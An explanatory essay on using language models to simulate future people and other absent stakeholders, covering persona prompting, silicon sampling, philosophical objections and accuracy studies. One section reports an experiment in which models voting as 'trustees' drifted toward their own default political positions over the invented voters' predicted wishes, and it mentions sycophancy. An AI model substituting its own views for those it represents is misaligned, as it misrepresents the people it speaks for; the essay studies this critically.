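# Simulating the preferences of future people and absent stakeholders with language models

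## People who cannot be consulted and the idea of simulating them

Many decisions affect people who cannot comment on them, such as a patient in a coma, a refugee whom no pollster has reached or a citizen of the next century. Researchers and public bodies have begun to use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to answer questions in their place. One example is EU Policy Lab's *PolyFutures* (2026), a two-day event that a unit of the European Commission ran in Brussels in April 2026 for policymakers, designers, academics and NGOs. Participants unpacked four backpacks of invented objects and then questioned the supposed owners, four young Europeans of the year 2040 voiced by AI software. EU Policy Lab's *Many futures, many voices* (2026) reports that participants, when asked which policies would help these four, replied that it is hard to design policy for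 people whose values "remain largely unknown".

The objection is a good one, but it applies to some absent people much more than to others. EU Policy Lab's *Coming of Age 20/40*, which describes how the designers made the four characters, presents them as young adults. Anyone who will be 18 to 30 in 2040 is already alive, and is now between nursery school and the later years of secondary school, so a researcher could talk to them. In the United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), world leaders reserved the term "future generations" for those "that do not yet exist", and the common principles of the United Nations system place children and youth among present generations. In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Mînzatu and Commissioner Micallef*, on the European Commission's 2026 strategy for fairness between generations, Mînzatu instead grouped people not yet born with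 those too young to speak for themselves, describing an "empty chair" at the table for both.

### Sorting the absent

An absent stakeholder is someone who is affected by a decision but takes no part in it. For any attempt to simulate them, it matters how much evidence about them exists and whether they could ever say that the simulation got them wrong.

Among absent stakeholders, the easiest to consult are living people whom nobody has reached. *The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) describes a three-day assembly of 19 students on how to make their campus more sustainable. The delegates had volunteered and were keen young environmentalists, and no university staff took part. Fulay and Roy used software to generate characters with missing perspectives, often local shopkeepers or the maintenance workers who would have to carry out the students' plans. Real maintenance workers were presumably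 nearby. There is also plenty of evidence about people like them (surveys of similar workers, census figures, whatever they have written themselves), and they could quickly correct a simulation if shown it. The same is true in principle of a refugee in a distant camp, though she is harder to reach and surveys of people like her are scarcer.

Other people are alive but cannot speak for themselves, and the evidence of what they want varies widely. An adult with advanced dementia may have left decades of choices and remarks, perhaps even written instructions about her care, whereas a newborn's parents have only its crying to interpret. These people can correct some guesses about their preferences but not others. Someone with dementia can push away a meal she dislikes, but that doesn't show whether she would want her house sold. Some people later become able to speak for themselves, as when a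 coma patient wakes or a child grows up. Sometimes the record and the person conflict. If a woman wrote at sixty that she would hate to live with dementia but seems content at eighty, her family could not decide which of the two to follow by gathering more evidence.

The dead can leave extensive records, including letters, wills, diaries and votes. Those who lived after opinion polling took hold in the 1930s may also have left survey answers. The record of a prolific letter-writer is richer than anything a pollster holds on most living people, but most surviving documents come from the literate and prosperous. Dead people cannot correct simulations of themselves, though a historian can challenge a simulated Victorian by producing a document that contradicts it.

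A person's own later self is an unusual example of someone who cannot be consulted. Suppose a woman of thirty is deciding how much to save for retirement and wants to know what she will think at seventy. She has complete access to her present self, and she can look at people of seventy who once resembled her. Her later self will be able to correct the forecast, but only after forty years, and by then the decision will have helped shape the person judging it.

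That leaves future people, in the strict sense of people who do not exist yet. The *Maastricht Principles*, a statement on the human rights of future generations, covers those born "years, decades, or many centuries in the future". There is no evidence about any of them as individuals, only about people in general. They will need water and shelter, demographers can estimate how many of them there will be, and the historical record shows how opinions have changed before, which may or may not be a guide to how they will change next. The range of birth dates matters because a child born in 2027 could, in her twenties, read the transcript of a simulation and disagree with it, while someone born in 2300 could do so only if the file survives, and by then everyone who had relied on it would be long dead.

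So the people who are hardest to consult are not always the ones with the least evidence about them. The dead can never reply but have left a record, whereas people who will soon be born have no record even though they will eventually be able to reply. A reply can inform a decision only if it comes before the decision is made, and for the most part only living people whom nobody has bothered to contact can still object in time.

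### What a language model does when it answers as someone else

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and calculates, for every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on a very large set of numbers inside the program, which developers set by training. During training, the program repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers each time to make the correct token a little more probable. Further training on examples and ratings of good answers turns the program into an assistant that follows instructions.

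A model's training data contains nothing from after its cut-off date. *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), by Claude's maker Anthropic, records that a version released on 1 September 2026 had training data running to June of that year. The last months before a cut-off also tend to be thinly covered. One likely reason is that people go on writing about any given month for years afterwards. For a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of the data but February 2025 as the end of its reliable knowledge. An instructor, meaning the person or body that sets up a simulation and receives its answers, can get round the cut-off for recent events by letting the model search the web or by pasting in documents. For 2040, though, these methods can supply only forecasts, plans and fiction by people who have not lived through it.

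To make a model answer as someone else, the user puts a description of that person, called a persona, before the question. Policy workshops used personas long before they used language models. A worksheet in the European Commission's *Futures of EU democracy* describes Zee, a 17-year-old German school student who lives in a small town, writes creatively and struggles with anxiety. Two unfinished lines, "My values are" and "My goals are", appear under the biography for someone to complete. A language model given the same biography will complete both in seconds, using the few facts on the sheet and patterns in writing by or about people like Zee.

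The model supplies P(answer | persona, question), the probability of each possible answer given the persona and question that precede it. Writing a persona changes only the text on which the model bases these probabilities. It does not change the model's weights or put the model in contact with the person described. A model prompted with a persona is called a simulated respondent, and putting survey questions to many of them in place of human participants is called silicon sampling.

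*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) reproduces a survey question that shows how this works. Respondents say what priority they would give to education spending if they were deciding what the US federal government should do to improve life for future generations, choosing from four answers that range from "a top priority" to "should not be done". The model is given a respondent's biography with the question and assigns a probability to each answer. These probabilities will probably differ between a retired teacher and a young tax accountant. One can take the most likely option as the respondent's answer, or draw many answers and look at their spread. But even a flawless simulation of this survey would only show what Americans now alive want done for future generations. The survey didn't ask anyone what those generations would want for themselves.

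### Preference, interest and value

Preferences, interests and values are different things, though people often use the words interchangeably. Suppose a town on a river is deciding whether to move a street of houses uphill. Anna, who is seventy and lives on the street, would rather keep her house than take a new flat on the hill. That is a preference, a ranking of options. She also has an interest in staying dry and in not losing her savings to a flood. An interest is whatever makes her life go better or worse, whether or not she has thought about it. Her preference comes from a value. She prizes her independence, and in the old house she manages without help. A value is a standard that she applies to many choices.

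A person's preferences, values and interests can differ. If engineers tell Anna that the street will flood within five years, she may come to prefer the flat while valuing her independence as much as before, since she would be less independent if she had to rely on rescuers to get out of her house. If she hears the engineers out and still wants to stay, her preference conflicts with at least one of her interests, and whoever speaks for her has to choose between them.

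The town can be confident that a child born on that street in 2060 will have an interest in not drowning. It has much weaker grounds for saying how much independence will matter to people of the child's generation, and almost none for saying whether this child would pick the house or the flat. Governments have mostly limited themselves to claims about interests. In the preamble to their declaration, the leaders at the United Nations undertook to safeguard the "needs and interests" of future generations, and the word "preference" does not occur there. A simulated respondent, by contrast, will readily produce statements of preference, and it can do so where the evidence would support, at most, a claim about an interest.

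### Who spoke for them before

Relatives have long spoken for people who are unconscious or very young, and executors carry out the wishes of the dead. Several countries have created public offices to represent people not yet born. Derek Walker, who gave the opening keynote at the Brussels event where participants questioned Zane and the others, holds one of these offices as Future Generations Commissioner for Wales. EU Policy Lab's *From polycrisis to PolyFutures* (2026) explains that his office is backed by the Well-being of Future Generations Act, a Welsh statute that requires public bodies to plan for the long term. The European Commission's *Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness* (2026) also cites Finland's Committee for the Future, a permanent parliamentary committee, and Malta's Guardian of Future Generations, which audits government departments for harm to future citizens. Officials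 like these argue in their own names about what later generations will need, rather than speaking as members of those generations.

Role-playing is closer to what a language model does. Some therapists have a client address an empty chair as though an absent person sat in it, and companies invent typical customers to check a design team's assumptions. Fulay and Roy got the idea for their software at an earlier student assembly, where participants struggled to play their assigned characters convincingly. The students' failure was at least informative, because when a student playing a janitor runs out of things to say, everyone at the table can see that nobody there knows what a janitor thinks.

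A language model can nearly always produce an answer, and asking it costs very little. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the price of the company's most capable generally available model as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A persona and question of 400 words come to about 720 tokens, if this version divides text as its predecessor did, and a reply of 150 words to about 270. The exchange costs a little under two cents, or about $17 per thousand exchanges, plus a charge for any reasoning the model writes before it answers. For that money, an instructor gets a respondent who is available at any hour, takes follow-up questions, and can switch from playing a shopkeeper to playing a pensioner. These advantages help explain the appeal of "AI Voice", a proposal by Konstantin Scheuermann and Angela Aristidou in the Stanford Social Innovation Review to use such systems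 as proxies for future generations and others who cannot argue for themselves.

The fluency also makes the output hard to judge. A model writes in the same easy first person whether it is simulating a maintenance worker on today's campus, about whom a great deal is known, or a citizen of 2300, about whom nothing is known, so a reader cannot tell from the prose which answer is supported by evidence.

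How much that matters depends on what the instructor claims for the result. The most modest claim is that a simulated voice prompted a meeting to discuss something it would have missed, which a made-up character could also do. It is much harder to show that the voice gives the answers the absent people would have given. A claim to represent those people needs a separate justification, since even a perfect forecast of what someone would say does not give the forecaster the standing to say it for them. Some more basic questions underlie these claims. Does a person who does not exist have preferences for a model to estimate? How often do simulated respondents match living people who can check the answers, and would they be as accurate for another decade or century, given that all of the model's text predates its cut-off? How would anyone detect a mistake if the absent people cannot object? How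 much of what the absent person appears to want was already in the persona that the instructor wrote?

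## What it means for a future person to have a preference

People who will be born in 2060 have no preferences today, so a simulation of them can only match something that will be true later or would be true under some condition. The three main candidates are what people at a given date will tell pollsters, what will meet their needs regardless of what they say, and what they would want if they knew the relevant facts and had thought the matter over.

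A simulation of future people's preferences can aim to predict what they will say, identify what would meet their needs, or work out what they would choose if they were better informed, and the correct answer can differ for each aim. Suppose a coastal town builds a sea wall in 2030, and by 2080 the sea has risen so far that the council asks residents whether to raise the wall or move the town inland. Seventy per cent say to raise it, so a simulation run in 2030 to predict their response would be correct if it produced that figure. But engineers put the chance of the wall failing within a generation at one in five, and a failure at night would drown hundreds of people, so the correct answer based on residents' needs is to move at once. Suppose also that most of the seventy per cent fear above all that a move would scatter them among strangers. At a month of hearings, they would learn the odds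 of failure and that a site big enough for the whole town will be ready in ten years. Most of them would then choose to patch the wall and leave together when the site is ready, which is the correct answer for a simulation of their informed preferences.

One can check the forecast by holding the poll in 2080. The reflective answer is harder to pin down, because it depends on what counts as knowing enough and thinking well. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) is an ambitious attempt to define it, as a goal for a future superintelligent machine. It proposes that the machine should act on what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had matured together for longer. In its simplest case, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it, but the diamond is in box B. In one ordinary sense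 Fred wants box B, and a friend who knew where the diamond was would not be helping him by handing him box A.

Most questions need a much longer chain of inference than that. Yudkowsky used "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now, and "spread" for how unpredictable the extrapolation becomes. He wanted the machine to leave options open and wait for people to decide when spread is large. He also wanted it to act more readily on a warning from these improved selves than on an instruction. He set a stricter limit between humans. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his disagreement is final, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to know Fred's deeper wishes while Fred objects. This limit does not protect people who do not exist yet, because they cannot object.

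Yudkowsky's procedure also begins with the people now alive and extrapolates later values from theirs. It assumes a machine with something like a readout of each person's mind, whereas a language model playing a citizen of 2080 works from a one-paragraph persona. The machine predicts what people will value, but its own decisions are among the main influences on those values, and Yudkowsky had not found a way to keep the calculation from looping forever.

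### Who will be there to ask

The same circularity occurs in much less ambitious simulations. Instructors usually simulate future people to help with a decision, and the decision changes those people.

Present choices can change which future people exist. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future* (1983), Derek Parfit compared two ways of causing a nuclear disaster. In the first, a lazy technician fails to check a tank of buried waste, and two centuries later it leaks, killing and injuring thousands of people. They would have existed whether or not he had checked the tank, so he has plainly made things worse for them. In the second, a community chooses the riskier of two energy policies because it offers a slightly higher standard of living for the next two hundred years, and a similar catastrophe follows. The choice of policy also affects whom people marry and when they conceive. A child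 conceived months later grows from a different pair of cells and is a different child. (Parfit gave the example of the 1974 British miners' strike, which made television close down an hour early and so changed the timing of thousands of conceptions.) After two centuries, probably nobody is alive who would have been born under both policies. The people harmed by the disaster therefore cannot complain that the safe policy would have been better for them, because they would never have existed under it and their lives are still worth living despite the harm.

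Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Parfit thought the objection to the risky policy was as strong as the objection to what the technician did, but he had to rest it on a different principle: when the same number of people will exist whatever we do, it counts against a choice if the people it produces fare worse than the people another choice would have produced. He admitted that he had no adequate reply to people who reject this principle. Roberts (2024) sorts later replies in *The Nonidentity Problem*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Some philosophers accept that such choices are not wrong. Others argue that a choice can harm or wrong a person without leaving her worse off than she would otherwise have been. Still others look for the fault in the chooser's motives.

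Some philosophers think the non-identity problem matters less in practice than its fame suggests. Tremmel (2018), in *Fact-insensitive thought experiments in climate ethics*, objects that Parfit ignores the "insignificant-causal-factors rejoinder" in his claim about risky climate policy. The rejoinder is roughly that a policy is only one of countless trivial influences on who is conceived. Roberts describes a related reply that, before anyone decides, any particular person's birth is extremely unlikely whichever policy is chosen, so it may be a mistake to treat her existence as a benefit that only the risky policy could bring. These replies may rescue the moral complaint, but they don't establish whom to simulate. If countless trivial events help determine who is born, that question is even less settled than Parfit supposed.

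A forecast of how a town's residents would answer a poll in 2080 doesn't need to specify which people will live there. The non-identity problem causes more trouble when a simulated respondent speaks as an individual with a grievance. If a simulated woman of 2230 says that her life would have been better had the town moved in 2030, she is describing a world in which she would almost certainly never have been born. She can still coherently say that the town would have been a better place, or that other people would have led better lives in it, but that is a policy judgement of a kind that anyone alive today could also make.

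Non-identity also affects whether a simulated person can represent a future one. In his last endnote, Parfit listed representation, promising and friendship among the relations that hold only between particular people, and he left them all out of his argument. A member of parliament represents constituents who exist, but until the town has made its choice, there is no particular resident of 2230 for a simulated resident to represent.

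### What they will have learned to want

Even if the same people would be born whatever the council did, its choice would still help to form their tastes and loyalties. In *Sour grapes* (1982), the political theorist Jon Elster raised the general problem against utilitarians, who judge policies by how well they satisfy people's wants. He asked why wants should settle a choice when they "may be shaped by a process that preempts the choice". His example is the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. By his own account, the fox loses nothing if he is excluded from the grapes, but he holds that opinion only because he expected to go without them. Elster called such wants adaptive preferences.

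Elster meant something fairly narrow by "adaptive preferences". Robeyns explains in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* that he had in mind an unconscious reaction to the discomfort of wanting what one cannot have. That description fits a sixty-year-old fisherman who loses his house to a relocation scheme and soon insists that he never liked the sea. His granddaughter, who grows up inland and never wanted anything else, is a different case because she has suppressed no earlier wish. It would be odd to call her fondness for her home a distortion.

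Her case is closer to an example in Krister Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (2007), in which a philosopher must choose between a teaching post in Oxford and a career as a folk fiddler in Sweden. If he goes to Oxford he will come to prefer academic life, and if he goes to Sweden he will come to prefer fiddling. Both preferences may be informed and sincere. He cannot decide by asking which career he will prefer, because that depends on which one he chooses.

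The coastal town faces the same difficulty. In the example above, the residents of 2080 had grown up behind a wall, and the question put to them took it for granted. Go back to 2030, when the council is still choosing between defence and relocation. Write V for what a resident prefers, t for the date and π for the policy adopted. A forecast of residents' preferences is an estimate of P(V | t, π), the distribution of preferences at that date given that policy. Suppose that 90 per cent of the people raised under either policy would endorse it, and that the rest would prefer the other one:

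P(prefers defence | 2080, defence) = 0.9

P(prefers defence | 2080, relocation) = 0.1

An instructor who asks a model what the residents of 2080 will want, and says nothing about the policy, has left out π. The answer will rest on some assumption about it all the same. If the simulation in effect gives probability q to the wall being built, then

P(prefers defence | 2080) = 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q.

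If q, the probability the simulation gives to defence, is 0.7, then 66 per cent of the simulated residents favour defence, and if q is 0.3, 34 per cent do. The share passes one half exactly when q does, so the simulated majority always favours the policy the simulation treated as more likely. If the persona mentions that the speaker grew up "behind the old sea wall", q is 1, and the instructor has decided the majority by writing the biography.

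Reporting both conditional figures would make the assumption visible, but with 90 per cent on each side, the council would have no basis for choosing. Richard Holton makes the general point in his preface to Elster's *Sour Grapes* that if preferences adapt without limit, whatever we do will satisfy them, so we cannot use them to decide what to do. Paul and Sunstein (2025) reach a similar conclusion about a popular legal test of government interventions, which is whether they leave people better off by their own lights. *As Judged by Themselves* argues that this test gives no single answer when an intervention leads to a life-changing experience, since people might be happy either way. Some theorists instead ask whether absent people would accept a representative's decision if they could, but in this town both sets of residents would.

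Uneven figures would not be a much safer basis for the council's decision. If 90 per cent endorsed the wall and only 60 per cent endorsed relocation, the gap might exist only because the town is better at teaching pride in a wall than in a new housing estate. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses the same worry about government nudges, which are small changes in presentation that steer people's choices. A person may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed her values.

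More information and reflection may not bring the two groups together either. Bykvist considers whether a person's possible selves would agree if each knew all the facts, including how he would feel in either life. Selves who want a thing only on condition that they go on wanting it would agree. Personal ideals lack that condition, since someone who wants to be honest now wants to be honest even in a future where he has stopped caring about it. If people raised behind the wall come to believe that a community ought to defend its land against the sea, and people raised inland that it ought to retreat, both groups could read every engineering report and still disagree. A simulation that aims at reflective preferences therefore also has to specify π.

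Bykvist's own solution is to compare how people would feel about each life while living it, instead of asking which life they would vote for. The invented numbers below show residents' feelings on a scale where zero is neutral.

| | Life behind the wall | Life inland |
|---|---|---|
| People raised behind the wall | 8 | 3 |
| People raised inland | 4 | 6 |

Each group prefers the life it has. On Bykvist's view, only the 8 and the 6 matter, because they measure how people feel about the lives they are actually leading, so the wall is the better choice. If the 6 were a 9, relocation would be better, even though no votes would have changed. McKerlie (2007), in *Comments on Krister Bykvist ‘Prudence for Changing Selves’*, agrees that someone whose choice will create one of two disagreeing selves should create the one with the higher well-being.

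This gives the council an answer only if someone can compare how strongly people who grew up in different circumstances feel. Bykvist compares one person's possible selves, whereas the council must compare two populations, which will share fewer members the further ahead it looks. A simulated respondent can rate its life at 8 out of 10, but that 8 may not mean the same as an 8 from a respondent with a different upbringing. The simulation is also now estimating how well future people's lives will go, rather than what they prefer.

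### Whether needs are stable enough

Many people would say that the exercise should have started with needs. Whatever the residents of 2080 think about walls, they will need clean water, protection from floods and some freedom to change course. Roberts says in passing that future generations will, "just like us", need a climate in which they can be healthy. Starting with needs also avoids both of the difficulties above, because future people will have these needs whoever they turn out to be and whatever they have learned to prefer.

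We can use the notation to test this by replacing V with a need, varying π, and checking whether the estimate changes. It does not change for the need for drinking water or the need not to drown. A model can also describe such needs without any knowledge of 2080, because people have had them in every recorded period. So a simulated resident's objection that a policy would poison the wells is well founded, but an instructor could have written it without a model.

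The council's task gets harder when it has to rank two tolerable policies. Safety favours relocation if the wall has a one-in-five chance of failing, but a more expensive wall might bring the chance down to one in a hundred, and somebody must then decide how much a further reduction is worth. People raised behind the wall may regard one in a hundred as a normal part of life by the sea, while people raised inland may find it mad. Although the need for safety is stable, how much people would give up for a little more of it probably varies. Health could favour either policy, because relocation removes the danger of drowning but may break up the families and friendships on which old people depend.

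Keeping options open looks like the safest of the three, and Yudkowsky recommended it where people's future wishes are unpredictable. The town could maintain the wall and also buy the inland site. That costs money that would otherwise go to schools or clinics, and the policy itself affects the people who grow up under it. For example, families who expect to leave within thirty years may stop repairing their houses. The council could also abandon the wall later more easily than it could bring people back to a town it had demolished.

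Needs are therefore much more useful for ruling out policies than for choosing among the rest. Paul and Sunstein hope that standards of welfare may settle the cases in which people would be happy either way. Somebody would have to compare the possible lives on the residents' behalf, though, and Paul and Sunstein grant that there are serious doubts about whether such different lives can be compared on one scale.

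### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists have long argued over how much judgement of this sort a representative may exercise. A delegate does what the people she represents say they want, while a trustee does what she thinks is best for them. Edmund Burke gave the classic defence of the trustee in 1774, when he told the electors of Bristol that a representative owes them his judgement and betrays them if he gives it up for their opinion. A delegate would use a forecast of what people will say, and a trustee would use an assessment of their needs. What people would want after informed reflection falls somewhere between the two, because a trustee who acts on it claims to be obeying an improved version of them.

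In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had language models act as both delegates and trustees. The researchers used GPT-4o to write biographies of 100 imaginary American voters, then had four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku) vote on 15 policies on behalf of each voter. Ten policies were contested, such as raising the minimum wage or increasing immigration. On the other five, including vaccination and carbon emissions, the researchers judged that experts largely agree. They also included a reversed wording of each policy to catch models that tend to answer yes. As delegates, the models predicted how the voter would vote. As trustees, they scored how good each outcome would be for the voter from 0 to 100, and a formula turned the scores into a vote.

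In one version the model gave a short-term and a long-term score for each outcome. With w as the weight on the short term,

U = w × (short-term score) + (1 − w) × (long-term score),

and the trustee votes yes if U is higher for yes than for no. In the other version the model scored six successive five-year periods, and the formula shrank each later score by a further factor of α:

U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + … + α⁵u₅.

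An α close to 1 treats the voter's distant years as nearly equal to the present ones.

One of the imaginary voters, Maria, is a Republican manager who looks after her elderly parents. As her delegate, Claude voted against universal healthcare, citing her party and her business background. As her trustee, it scored a yes vote at 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and a no vote at 75 and 50. With these scores, the formula gives a yes vote when w is below one half and a no vote otherwise. Maria's biography does not specify w. The researchers varied it deliberately, but in a working system the instructor would have to choose a value, which would decide her vote.

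Fulay and colleagues also asked each model for its own view of every policy, without assigning it a voter, and called this its default. The defaults leaned liberal on contested questions. The table shows the percentage of votes on contested policies that agreed with the model's default. The trustee's formula here is weighted towards the long term.

| Votes cast by or for | As delegate | As trustee |
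|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57 | 72 |
| Claude Haiku | 65 | 78 |
| GPT-4o | 63 | 83 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62 | 73 |
| Republican profiles | 19 | 62 |
| Independent profiles | 78 | 81 |
| Democratic profiles | 92 | 86 |
| Profiles earning under $50,000 | 54 | 76 |
| Profiles earning over $100,000 | 73 | 78 |

When the models judged what was good for people (the trustee role) instead of predicting how they would vote (the delegate role), their votes moved towards the models' own default positions, most of all for the profiles whose predicted votes had agreed least with those defaults. Support for more immigration rose from 59 per cent to 92 per cent. Claude Sonnet was an exception on the minimum wage. Its default was against an increase, but its trustee votes agreed with that default slightly less often than its delegate votes did. All four models are well behind the best of late 2026, but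 the two larger ones generally showed wider gaps between the roles than the smaller models in the same families, so there is little reason to expect that the effect has disappeared in newer models.

On the five policies with expert agreement, the trustee votes mostly moved towards the experts. Support for restricting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75 per cent to nearly 100. Fulay and colleagues count this as a possible benefit of trusteeship. It may be one, because a delegate that only repeats what people already think comes close to sycophancy, a model's tendency to please its user at the cost of accuracy. But the models' defaults on these policies almost always matched the experts' positions, so the experiment cannot show whether the models reasoned their way to the better-informed answer or simply drifted to their defaults. The same drift appeared on the contested policies, where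 there was no expert agreement, which makes it hard to dismiss drift as the explanation here too.

The voters were also imaginary, as the researchers acknowledge, so no real Maria could report whether the delegate had voted as she would have or whether the trustee had understood her interests. With living people, researchers could ask, and could compare a trustee's vote with the person's own stated wish. In the experiment, the shift among Republican profiles was only a difference between the models' guesses at how invented voters would vote and the same models' judgements of what would be good for those voters. A resident of 2080 has not stated a wish. A delegate for her would have to work from a forecast made with the policy already assumed, and if a trustee for her drifted towards the model's default, researchers would have no vote of her own to compare it with.

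## How a simulated respondent is built

GPT-4o invented the voters in that experiment, but many researchers who simulate respondents start from records of real people. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023) introduced this method under the name silicon sampling in *Out of One, Many*. They took records from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters, and rewrote each as a few first-person sentences about the respondent's race, age, politics and other traits. They then had GPT-3, a language model from 2020, complete a sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for", and recorded the probabilities it gave to the candidates' names.

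The survey supplied the mix of people because biographies written by GPT-3 would have reflected whoever is most prominent in its training text rather than the electorate. GPT-3 only predicted how each kind of person would answer.

Later researchers have changed nearly every part of this procedure, but the order of work is much the same. The instructor chooses a population, writes personas for its members, adds any further sources, puts the question and reads off an answer. If persona i stands for a share wᵢ of the population, the estimated share of people who give answer a is

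P̂(a) = Σᵢ wᵢ × P(a | personaᵢ, question),

where the shares wᵢ add up to 1. Suppose the coastal town's council wants to know in 2030 how its present residents would vote on building the sea wall, and makes do with three personas. The numbers are invented.

| Persona | Share of the town | Probability of a yes | Share × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retired homeowner | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Young tenant | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
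| Harbour worker | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Whole town | 1.0 | | 0.64 |

An estimated 64 per cent would vote yes. Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, a paper on simulated consumers, distinguish two ways such a figure can be wrong: the panel may contain the wrong people, or the right people may give the wrong answers. If tenants really make up half the town and retired homeowners only three tenths, the same answers give 56 per cent. If, in addition, only 20 per cent of real tenants would vote yes, not 40, the true figure is 46 per cent and the wall is voted down. The council could correct the shares from a census, but it would have to ask real tenants to discover its mistake about how they would vote. Correcting only the shares would increase the error from that mistake from 6 points to 10, because tenants would then count for more.

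### Choosing the people and describing them

A simple way to get a realistic mix of personas is to base each one on a real respondent's complete record. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) instead drew each attribute separately from population totals. If 40 per cent of a town is over sixty and 10 per cent are students, about 4 per cent of the personas will be students over sixty, however many such people live there.

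Whoever writes the persona also has to decide which attributes to include. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) used eight: gender, age, education, employment, occupation, income, religion and ethnicity. They put the same questions to two fairly small open models with and without these personas, and found no clear overall gain from the personas. This may be partly because none of the attributes was political. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, which tested GPT-4.1-mini on ten questions from the American election survey, ideology and party were the only attributes that came close to reproducing the differences between real subgroups. This is a problem for personas of people in 2080, because no one knows which parties will exist then.

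The wording of the description also affects accuracy. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, described a respondent from the American South in three ways: with an answer to an earlier question about where they live, with a first-person statement ("I currently reside in the South"), and with an instruction to answer as if one lived there. With the largest model they tested, the instruction's predictions were about 1.5 times as far from real survey results as those of the question-and-answer version.

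An instructor who only wants to start a discussion does not need weights. In Fulay and Roy's student assembly, the software chose the missing stakeholders using background on the event and a live transcript. It gave each one an income, an occupation, a political leaning, a life story and a low, medium or high interest in sustainability. It then wrote their reflections on the debate, and students could ask it to draft a question for the expert panel from a character's point of view. This did not require finding out how many maintenance workers the campus employs, but for the same reason the output could not be used to estimate what share of them held a given view.

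### Putting the question and reading off the answer

A survey question usually comes with a fixed list of options, and the prompt may also specify how the model should reply. The role-play prompt in *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) includes the instruction "Do not hedge or speak in generalities". This is reasonable when the prompt also contains the participant's earlier answers. In a simulation of someone born in 2060, it would suppress hedging that might have warned readers how little evidence the model had.

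The person running the simulation can question the personas one at a time, clearing the model's context after each, or ask for a whole set of respondents in a single prompt. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) calls the first method slow silicon sampling and the second fast silicon sampling. The fast method costs much less.

Researchers traditionally obtain P(a | persona, question) either by collecting many replies from the same persona and counting them, or by reading the model's probabilities for the options directly, as Argyle and colleagues did. The two methods should agree, so if the young tenant has a 0.4 probability of saying yes, about 40 replies in 100 should be yes.

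Neither way works well with models trained as assistants. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, instructed GPT-4o to answer A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent of the time. In 200 separate calls, it answered A every time. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78 per cent of calls. They also had personas answer each survey question 50 times, and for 57 per cent of the persona-question pairs, all 50 replies were the same. Reading the probabilities directly does not help, because nearly all the probability is on one option. The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant seems largely responsible. In three families of open models, the plain text predictors came closer on average to the requested proportions than the assistants built from them. Argyle and colleagues used GPT-3,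 a plain text predictor, so what worked for them may not work with a modern chatbot.

In the coastal town, a model that always gives each persona's most likely answer turns the probabilities 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6 into 1, 0 and 1. The estimate rises from 64 to 70 per cent, and the results no longer include any tenants who want the wall or homeowners who oppose it.

Jang and colleagues more than halved the distance from real survey results by having the model state the percentages for the whole population in a single reply. That prompt contained no personas, so an instructor who needs only a population figure may do better without simulated people. Fast silicon sampling may benefit from the same ability, since GPT-4o also came close to the requested proportions when it listed many sample answers in one reply. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) describes a compromise in which the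 model states a distribution for each persona and the researchers combine these by group. For simulations that need one answer per persona, Jang and colleagues suggest shuffling the options and rewording the question between calls. This cut the error by about a fifth, although the added variety comes from changes to the question and not from the persona.

### Interviews, past answers and training

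A model given only a line of demographics has to guess nearly everything else about a person. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI voice interviewer speak to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. It began with set questions about their lives and improvised follow-ups. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. To simulate a participant, the researchers put the whole transcript into the prompt and told the model to imitate that person. They have since rerun the work with Claude Opus 5.5 and compared interviews with other inputs.

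The model predicted a person's remaining survey answers much better from an interview or from earlier survey answers than from demographics, and better still from both together. A short paragraph that participants wrote about themselves worked no better than demographics. The interviews worked partly because a transcript contained the answer to about one scored question in ten. For another four in ten, it gave grounds for an inference. For example, a participant who mentions studying full-time probably has no supervisor at work. Much shorter interviews might work nearly as well, since removing a random 80 per cent of each transcript lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points. But even the full interviews did not help the model predict how participants would behave in games played for real money.

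Two later projects obtain the interviews differently. *InterviewSim* (2026) uses archived public interviews, which saves the cost of new ones but limits the method to people who have already been interviewed publicly. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, built a website on which an AI agent interviews its user, keeps notes and joins debates in the user's name. The user can correct the notes and anything the agent has written. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone were more alike than those written after a fresh interview on the topic, and in one debate 36 of 54 began with the same phrase. Longer notes did not make the opinions more distinctive. Low and colleagues suspect that the model's own default view influenced them. However, only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, and users who agree should produce similar opinions.

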